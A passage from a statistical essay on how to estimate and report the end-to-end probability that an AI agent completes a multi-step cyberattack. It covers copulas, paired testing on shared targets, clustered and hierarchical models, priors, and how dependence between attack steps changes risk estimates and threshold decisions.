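Statisticians disagree about how serious the problem is. *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (2019) argues that with discrete outcomes "one can never detach the copula from the marginals", and criticizes other work for playing this down. *A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016) cites researchers who see no major practical consequences, but also warns that some copulas allow a much narrower range of dependence with discrete outcomes. For example, if two steps each succeed with probability 0.5, the Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern copula can't raise their joint probability above 0.3125, so it can't represent the running example's 0.41. For attack steps, the problem seems to have no major practical consequences as long as the analyst stays with the steps and success rates that the tests covered. The table shows why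 it matters when extrapolating beyond them.

Testing at several levels of difficulty would narrow the choice of copula family. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024), which uses copulas to simulate missing data, notes that more distinct probabilities fix the copula at more points. An evaluator could, for example, measure joint success on groups of targets with average success rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 and see which family fits all three. This requires assuming that the same copula holds for every group.

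### Three or more steps

Knowing the joint distribution of every pair of steps may not determine the probability that three steps all succeed. In the earlier coin example, the third step succeeded if the two coins matched, and all three steps succeeded with probability 1/4. If the third step succeeds when the coins differ instead, each pair is still independent and each step still succeeds half the time, but the three never succeed together. A Gaussian copula with all correlations at zero gives 1/8 in both cases.

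Strong pairwise correlation narrows the range for the probability that all three steps succeed. Suppose each step succeeds half the time and each pair succeeds together with probability 0.41. Let t be the probability that all three succeed. The probability that only the first succeeds is 0.5 − 2 × 0.41 + t. Since this can't be negative, t is at least 0.32, and it is at most 0.41. The model with two kinds of target gives 0.365, as does the Gaussian copula fitted to the same pairs.

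With ten steps, most of that precision is gone, and the joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.40. It is zero if, for example, nine randomly chosen steps succeed in 47 per cent of attacks, five in 15 per cent and none in the rest. Each pair of steps then succeeds together in 41 per cent of attacks, but all ten never do. It is hard to imagine an agent that behaves like this, but the behaviour is consistent with the pairwise data, so ruling it out requires an assumption about the cause of the dependence.

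### Two kinds of correlation in a Monte Carlo model

Risk analysts often give a leaf a range of possible probabilities. A Monte Carlo model draws a probability for every leaf, calculates the root probability, and repeats this thousands of times. Such a model can involve two kinds of correlation. Outcomes are correlated if B tends to succeed in the same attacks as A1. Estimates are correlated if, when A1's true probability is higher than the analyst's best guess, B's is likely to be higher too. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues call the first lower-level dependence and the second upper-level dependence.

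Suppose the analyst is certain about A2 and C but thinks the true probabilities of A1 and B are each equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of the root probability over many draws.

| | Average root probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Both independent | 0.195 | 0.044 |
| Estimates always equal, outcomes independent | 0.199 | 0.060 |
| Estimates independent, outcomes correlated at 0.64 | 0.260 | 0.044 |
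| Estimates always equal, outcomes correlated at 0.64 | 0.264 | 0.060 |

Correlating the estimates barely changes the average but makes the forecast about a third more uncertain, because an error about A1 can no longer cancel an error about B. Correlating the outcomes raises the average by a third and does not change the uncertainty. So an analyst who knows that the steps tend to succeed together, but enters this as a correlation between the estimates, gets an average of 0.199 instead of about 0.26.

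The same setting is correct if the range represents differences between targets, like the 0.9 and 0.1 for the two kinds of target. If a Monte Carlo model mixes both kinds of range in one distribution, readers can't tell how much of the spread comes from ignorance.

Correlation between estimates matters more when the estimates are more uncertain. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues combine two probabilities estimated from small samples, one from 5 successes in 6 trials and the other from 16 in 20. They find that dependence between the estimates can affect the result as much as correlation between the outcomes. They think few analysts have dealt with this issue and most assume that the estimates are independent.

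### Copulas in security research

Xu and colleagues model infections spreading through a network, and apply copulas to the probabilities that the attacks on a machine fail. In one example, ten machines surround a central one. At each time step, an infected neighbour infects the central machine with probability 0.05, a malicious website does so with probability 0.2, and an infected machine recovers with probability 0.5. A Gaussian copula joins the website attack to the attacks from neighbours. As its correlation rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the central machine's long-run probability of infection falls from 0.40 to 0.35, compared with 0.38 under independence.

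Xu and colleagues call dependence positive if it makes infection more likely, so their tables list a correlation of 0.5 as negative dependence, although it is positive in the usual sense. When they advise defenders to aim for negative dependence, they mean making the attacks on a machine succeed or fail together. The effect in this example is modest, and the parameters are invented. They take the copulas as given and leave open which kinds of dependence occur in practice.

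Li and colleagues model the probability that a connected car suffers both a hardware failure and a successful cyberattack by a certain time. In simulations with a Frank copula and components early in their life, moving from independence to moderately strong dependence raises this probability from 0.074 to 0.123. The direction is right because both failures together form an AND node, but the size of the increase is doubtful. With the parameters they list, their formula gives a hardware failure probability of about 0.042 by that time, and the joint probability can't be higher than that under any copula.

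Work with real incident data is scarcer. *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024) estimates a copula between the numbers of data breaches by hackers and by insiders. Very high counts of the two seem to occur independently, though the many periods with no hacking breaches make the paper's plot harder to interpret. Such counts may help an insurer, but they contain no information about the steps within an attack.

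Nobody seems to have published a copula model of an attack tree or attack graph. Fault-tree researchers have occasionally used copulas. For example, *Multi-dimensional T-S dynamic fault tree analysis method involving failure correlation* joins component failure distributions with a multi-dimensional copula. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* lists other methods for attack trees. Yager gives one algorithm for independent actions and another for dependent ones, and Bortot, Fedrizzi and Giove use Choquet integrals, a kind of average in which the weight of a group of actions can differ from the sum of its members' weights.

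One reason for the lack of copulas may be that analysts usually prefer to model the cause of the dependence. In *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025), two fault trees share some components. The method fixes whether each shared component has failed, treats the trees as independent in each case, and combines the results. *An Approach to Incorporating Uncertainty in Network Security Analysis* does something similar for attack graphs by writing each connection as a logical expression of independent yes/no variables. Such expressions can represent any joint distribution of the connections, including any that a copula could produce. A copula needs fewer inputs and doesn't require the analyst to know why the steps succeed together, but as a result the model gives no indication of whether the dependence would hold for a different target or agent.

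## How should an evaluator estimate and report the end-to-end probability?

An evaluator who tests A1 and B against the same targets can measure how often both succeed instead of guessing a correlation or choosing a copula. This joint rate is an average over targets and agent settings, so the evaluator has to decide which ones to include before running any tests.

### Choosing the population and the leaves

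*New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also draws Milletarì and Kundu's distinction between a benchmark's own tasks and the wider set. An organisation that tests an agent against its own ten networks may care only about those ten, but a developer making a claim about company networks in general has to treat the tested ones as a sample.

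The token budget is part of the reference population too. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a recent model given 2.5 million tokens per task had an 80 per cent chance of completing security tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance on tasks that take about four hours. Because the steps of a real attack share one budget, four separate tests with 10 million tokens each do not measure how the model would perform in an attack with 10 million tokens in total.

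Scaffolds need a similar decision. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated the reliability of rankings from 22 agent benchmarks, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most of the uncertainty came from having so few scaffolds.

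Hardy and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. Two scaffolds could therefore give the same success rates for A1 and B but differ in how often both succeed. If attackers might use any of several scaffolds, the evaluator has to run the paired tests with more than one of them.

Next, the evaluator marks which leaves share a skill, as A1 and B do in the running example, ideally before seeing any results. A tree with ten leaves has 45 pairs of leaves, so even if all the leaves were independent, about two pairs would look correlated by chance at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

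### A table of 100 targets

Suppose the evaluator tests A1 once and B once on each of 100 targets, with these results:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 succeeds | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| A1 fails | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Under independence, each of the four inner cells would contain about 25 targets. The observed joint rate is 0.41, so the covariance is 0.41 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16 and the correlation is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. If A2 and C are independent of the rest, the root probability is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.41 = 0.262.

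Now suppose the evaluator tests A1 on 100 targets and B on 100 others, and each succeeds on 50. These results are equally likely whether the joint rate is 0.25 or 0.41, so they fit a root probability of 0.195 as well as one of 0.262. Testing more separate targets would not help distinguish the two. The paired design also takes 200 tests but needs only half as many targets. If an evaluator uses the same targets but publishes only the two success rates, readers still can't tell which root probability is right.

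Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks as having three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The evaluator has to plan the pairing in the first stage because later analysis cannot recreate it.

The joint rate has a standard error of √(0.41 × 0.59 / 100) = 0.049. Multiplying by 0.42 gives a standard error of about 0.02 for the root, if every other number is exact. Including the sampling error in B's own success rate raises this to 0.029. If the values for A2 and C also come from 100 tests each, the standard error becomes 0.036, and an approximate 95 per cent interval for the root runs from 0.19 to 0.33.

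The product rule's 0.195 is just inside that interval, but this does not cast doubt on the dependence. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about how often each step succeeds, which affects both estimates in much the same way. Their difference is 0.067, with a standard error of about 0.01.

The evaluator could avoid assuming that A2 and C are independent by testing all four leaves on the same 100 targets and counting the targets on which the successful leaves make up a complete attack. That count would reflect any dependence caused by differences between targets. However, the standard error would be larger, about 0.044.

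As in other prepared-start tests, the agent attempts B in a fresh run, so neither design captures dependence within a run.

### What repeated runs add

The same table could arise in two ways. The agent might succeed at each step with probability 0.9 on familiar targets and 0.1 on unfamiliar ones, as in the running example. Or its results on each target might be the same in every run, so that it succeeds at both steps on 41 of the targets, fails at both on another 41, and so on.

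Both explanations give a root probability of 0.262 for an attacker with one attempt at each step. If the attacker can try B three times, the probability rises to 0.309 under the first explanation and stays at 0.262 under the second. Running A1 a second time on every target would help distinguish the two explanations. The second result would match the first about 82 per cent of the time under the first explanation, which has two kinds of target, and every time under the second, in which results never change.

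Repeated runs improve precision much less than additional targets do. For an average success rate, Milletarì and Kundu derive

variance of the estimate = (variance between targets + run-to-run variance / runs per target) / number of targets

More runs reduce only the run-to-run part of the variance, while more targets reduce both parts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which question difficulty is uniformly distributed. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third and asking it four times halves it, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

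The next table applies this reasoning to the joint rate of A1 and B, using the two kinds of target. The evaluator multiplies the two success rates for each target and then averages the products.

| Targets | Runs of each step per target | Standard error for these targets only | Standard error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.012 | 0.042 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0 | 0.040 |
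| 500 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.022 |

Repeated runs help a lot if an organisation only wants to know about its own networks. For drawing conclusions about networks in general, testing 500 targets once each is far better than testing 100 targets five times each. Two or three runs per target may still be a sensible compromise if targets are expensive to set up or attackers are likely to retry.

If an attack needs the same kind of step twice, squaring the observed success rate overestimates, on average, the probability that both steps succeed. Suppose B succeeds in three of five runs on one target. Squaring 0.6 gives 0.36, but only 3 of the 10 pairs of runs consist of two successes, so the unbiased estimate is 0.30. Milletarì and Kundu give the general formula. Multiplying the rates for A1 and B on the same target avoids this bias because the two rates come from separate runs.

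### Clustered standard errors

The analysis has to treat the target as the unit, because repeated runs against one target are not independent evidence about the wider population of targets. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) does this for 15 tasks with five runs each, using a cluster bootstrap. It draws 15 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all five runs of each, recalculates the success rate and repeats this 10,000 times. The resulting intervals are typically about 1.5 times as wide as they would have been if every run had been treated as independent.

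For an attack tree, each draw should also keep together the results for all the leaves tested on that target, because drawing the results for A1 and B separately would lose the pairing between them.

Targets may come in groups, for example if one company manages several of the networks. If all of that company's networks gave the same result, they would count as a single target. Miller found a comparable effect in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where accounting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

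### A hierarchical logistic model

The calculation from the table is enough when every target has the same number of runs and only two leaves share a skill. For less tidy data, the evaluator can fit a hierarchical logistic model, which extends the Rasch model by letting the agent's effective skill vary between targets and runs. The log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), at step j on target i in run r are

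μⱼ + uᵢⱼ + vᵢᵣ

Here μⱼ is how easy the step is in general, uᵢⱼ is how much easier or harder it is on this target, and vᵢᵣ is how well this run is going across all steps. The model draws the u values for A1 and B on each target from a joint normal distribution, and the evaluator estimates that distribution's two standard deviations and correlation.

Repeated runs on each target show how much u varies. Estimating how much v varies requires runs that attempt both A1 and B, because if a run tests only one step, a failure caused by a poor initial plan looks the same as one caused by bad luck. Hardy and colleagues similarly could not separate the interaction of task, model and scaffold from random variation between runs, because they rarely had two runs with the same combination.

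An average success rate doesn't show how much results vary between runs of the same problem or from one problem to another. In an example from NIST, a group of language models scored about 83 per cent on both a set of reasoning problems about tables and a set about logical fallacies. Results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem, but more from one problem to another. Two attack steps with the same success rate could differ in this way, and only variation between targets can make separately tested steps tend to succeed together.

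To calculate the end-to-end probability, the evaluator simulates many targets from the fitted distribution, applies the product rules to each one and averages the results. Setting u and v to zero instead gives the probability only for a typical target. In the running example, A1 and B each succeed half the time on such a target, so this calculation gives 0.195 again, even though the fitted model includes the dependence.

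It is also a mistake to estimate the variation at B using only the attacks that get past A1. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which measures how repeatable agents' scores are, warns that selecting runs by their outcome can bias the variance. In the running example, the variance of B's success probability is 0.16 across all targets but only 0.058 across the attacks that pass A1, because nine-tenths of those attacks are on familiar targets.

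### Small samples and priors

Estimates of the correlation are very uncertain when there are few targets. The next table assumes that the true correlation is 0.64 and that each step succeeds half the time.

| Targets | Standard error of the correlation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.30 to 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.43 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.49 to 0.79 |

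Steps that rarely succeed are much harder to study. Suppose two steps each succeed on 5 per cent of targets, with a correlation of 0.3. Both then succeed on about 1.7 per cent of targets, 6.7 times as often as the product rule predicts. But an evaluator who tests 100 targets has an 18 per cent chance of never seeing both steps succeed on the same target.

Approaches to small samples differ. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present hierarchical models from AISI and recommend them even for fewer than 20 results. These models use partial pooling, which combines the results for one target with those for the others. If the agent fails at B in both of its two runs on a target, its raw success rate there is 0, but pooling would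 give 0.11 with the two kinds of target in the running example.

Pooling makes the estimate for each target more stable, but an evaluator with one agent and one pair of steps has no other correlations to pool. With few targets, the result therefore depends heavily on the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data. One example by Luettgau and colleagues compares a model's performance in two subject areas, using a prior in which the standard deviation between areas is usually below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The joint rate of 0.41 in the running example would require a standard deviation between targets of about 4. An evaluator who used the prior from Luettgau and colleagues' example would get an estimate close to 0.195, even with the 100 paired results.

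They recommend simulating results from the prior before looking at the data. This would reveal the problem, because nearly all the simulated joint rates would be close to 0.25. They answer the criticism that priors are subjective by arguing that analysts state them openly, so others can challenge them.

### Complete attacks as a check

The evaluator should also run some complete attacks in an isolated test range, although these are an inefficient way to measure the correlation. At 80 per cent power, distinguishing a root probability of 0.262 from 0.195 takes about 290 complete attacks, whereas detecting a correlation of 0.64 takes about 20 paired targets.

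Complete attacks include what separate tests leave out, such as carry-over, a shared token budget or a route the analyst forgot to put in the tree. If the estimate of 0.262 is right, about 95 per cent of experiments with 50 complete attacks would have between 7 and 19 successes. Twenty-five successes would be strong evidence that the estimate leaves something out, while ten would be consistent with both 0.262 and 0.195.

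The evaluator should save the outcome of every step in every run and the reason each run ended, because refusals and token limits can distort the measured dependence between steps.

### What to report for different purposes

Forecasting losses or comparing defences requires a central estimate. In the running example, it would be 0.262 with a standard error of 0.036, based on paired tests of A1 and B and the assumption that A2 and C are independent. Publishing the four counts in the table lets readers recalculate the estimate under other assumptions. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters as well as the number of questions, and the correlation when two models answer the same questions. These figures are also useful for two attack steps. The product rule's 0.195 belongs beside the central estimate so that readers can see how much the dependence adds.

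Without paired tests, a sensitivity range is more honest than a single number. With the leaf values of the running example,

P(root) = 0.195 + 0.105 × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of A1 and B. For correlations from 0 to 1, this gives the earlier range of 0.195 to 0.30. The range leaves out sampling error in the leaf values, so readers should not take it for a confidence interval.

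The formula also helps an evaluator apply thresholds. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if the end-to-end probability exceeds 0.25. The estimate reaches 0.25 when ρ is 0.52, so the decision depends on whether the correlation is above that value. With the paired data, the evaluator can also estimate the chance that the true probability exceeds 0.25, which is about 63 per cent. Luettgau and colleagues recommend probabilistic judgements of this kind because a point estimate gives no guidance close to a threshold.

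A claim that an agent lacks a capability needs an upper bound, and here assuming independence is especially risky. The work on component testing that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite, by Bishop and Povyakalo, gives a bound that does not need this assumption. If N tests spread over the steps of an attack all fail, then with confidence 1 − α the probability that every step succeeds is at most

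log(1/α) / N

An evaluator needs 369 failed tests to show with 97.5 per cent confidence that a four-step attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. If the steps were independent, three failed tests of each step, or 12 in total, would be enough. A claim based on those 12 tests would depend almost entirely on the independence assumption. Even the 369 tests are not enough if completing the earlier steps gives the agent an advantage that a prepared start does not.

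The token budget also affects the estimate. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the tokens run out. No model it tested completed *The Last Ones* with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have seen no completions.

### Does modelling dependence add false precision?

Many leaf probabilities are guesses, and a critic could say that adding a correlation only makes them look more scientific. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) raises a related objection to attack trees, which it rejects partly because experts might have to supply an impossible number of estimates and because modelling the dependence between so many quantities could lead to overfitting. Instead, it divides attacks into broad tactics from a public catalogue and asks experts for the probability that all uses of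 one tactic in an attack succeed. This accounts for the possibility that a method that worked once will work again, but not for dependence between different tactics.

The critic has a point about short attacks, where better leaf values would improve the estimate more than a better correlation would. If A1 and B could each have any success probability from 0.3 to 0.7, the product rule gives a root probability anywhere from 0.09 to 0.33, a range much wider than the 0.067 that the correlation adds.

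The opposite is true for a long attack. In the earlier example of ten steps at 0.5, the product rule gave 0.001 and the model with two kinds of target gave 0.174. Raising every leaf value to 0.7 would increase the product only to 0.028. An analyst who reports 0.001 because the correlation is unknown claims much more than the evidence supports.

Leaving out the correlation is also a guess, because it sets the correlation to zero. If the steps share a skill, we know in advance that zero is too low, but without paired tests, 0.64 would be just as arbitrary. The analyst can instead vary a single correlation from 0 to 1 without claiming to have measured it. Overfitting is mainly a danger for models with a separate number for every combination of steps.

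An analyst who has to rely on experts can also ask them how likely B would be to succeed if the agent had got past A1 by itself. If they say 0.7, the joint rate is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the root probability is 0.237. The 0.7 is still a guess, but readers can see it and disagree with it.
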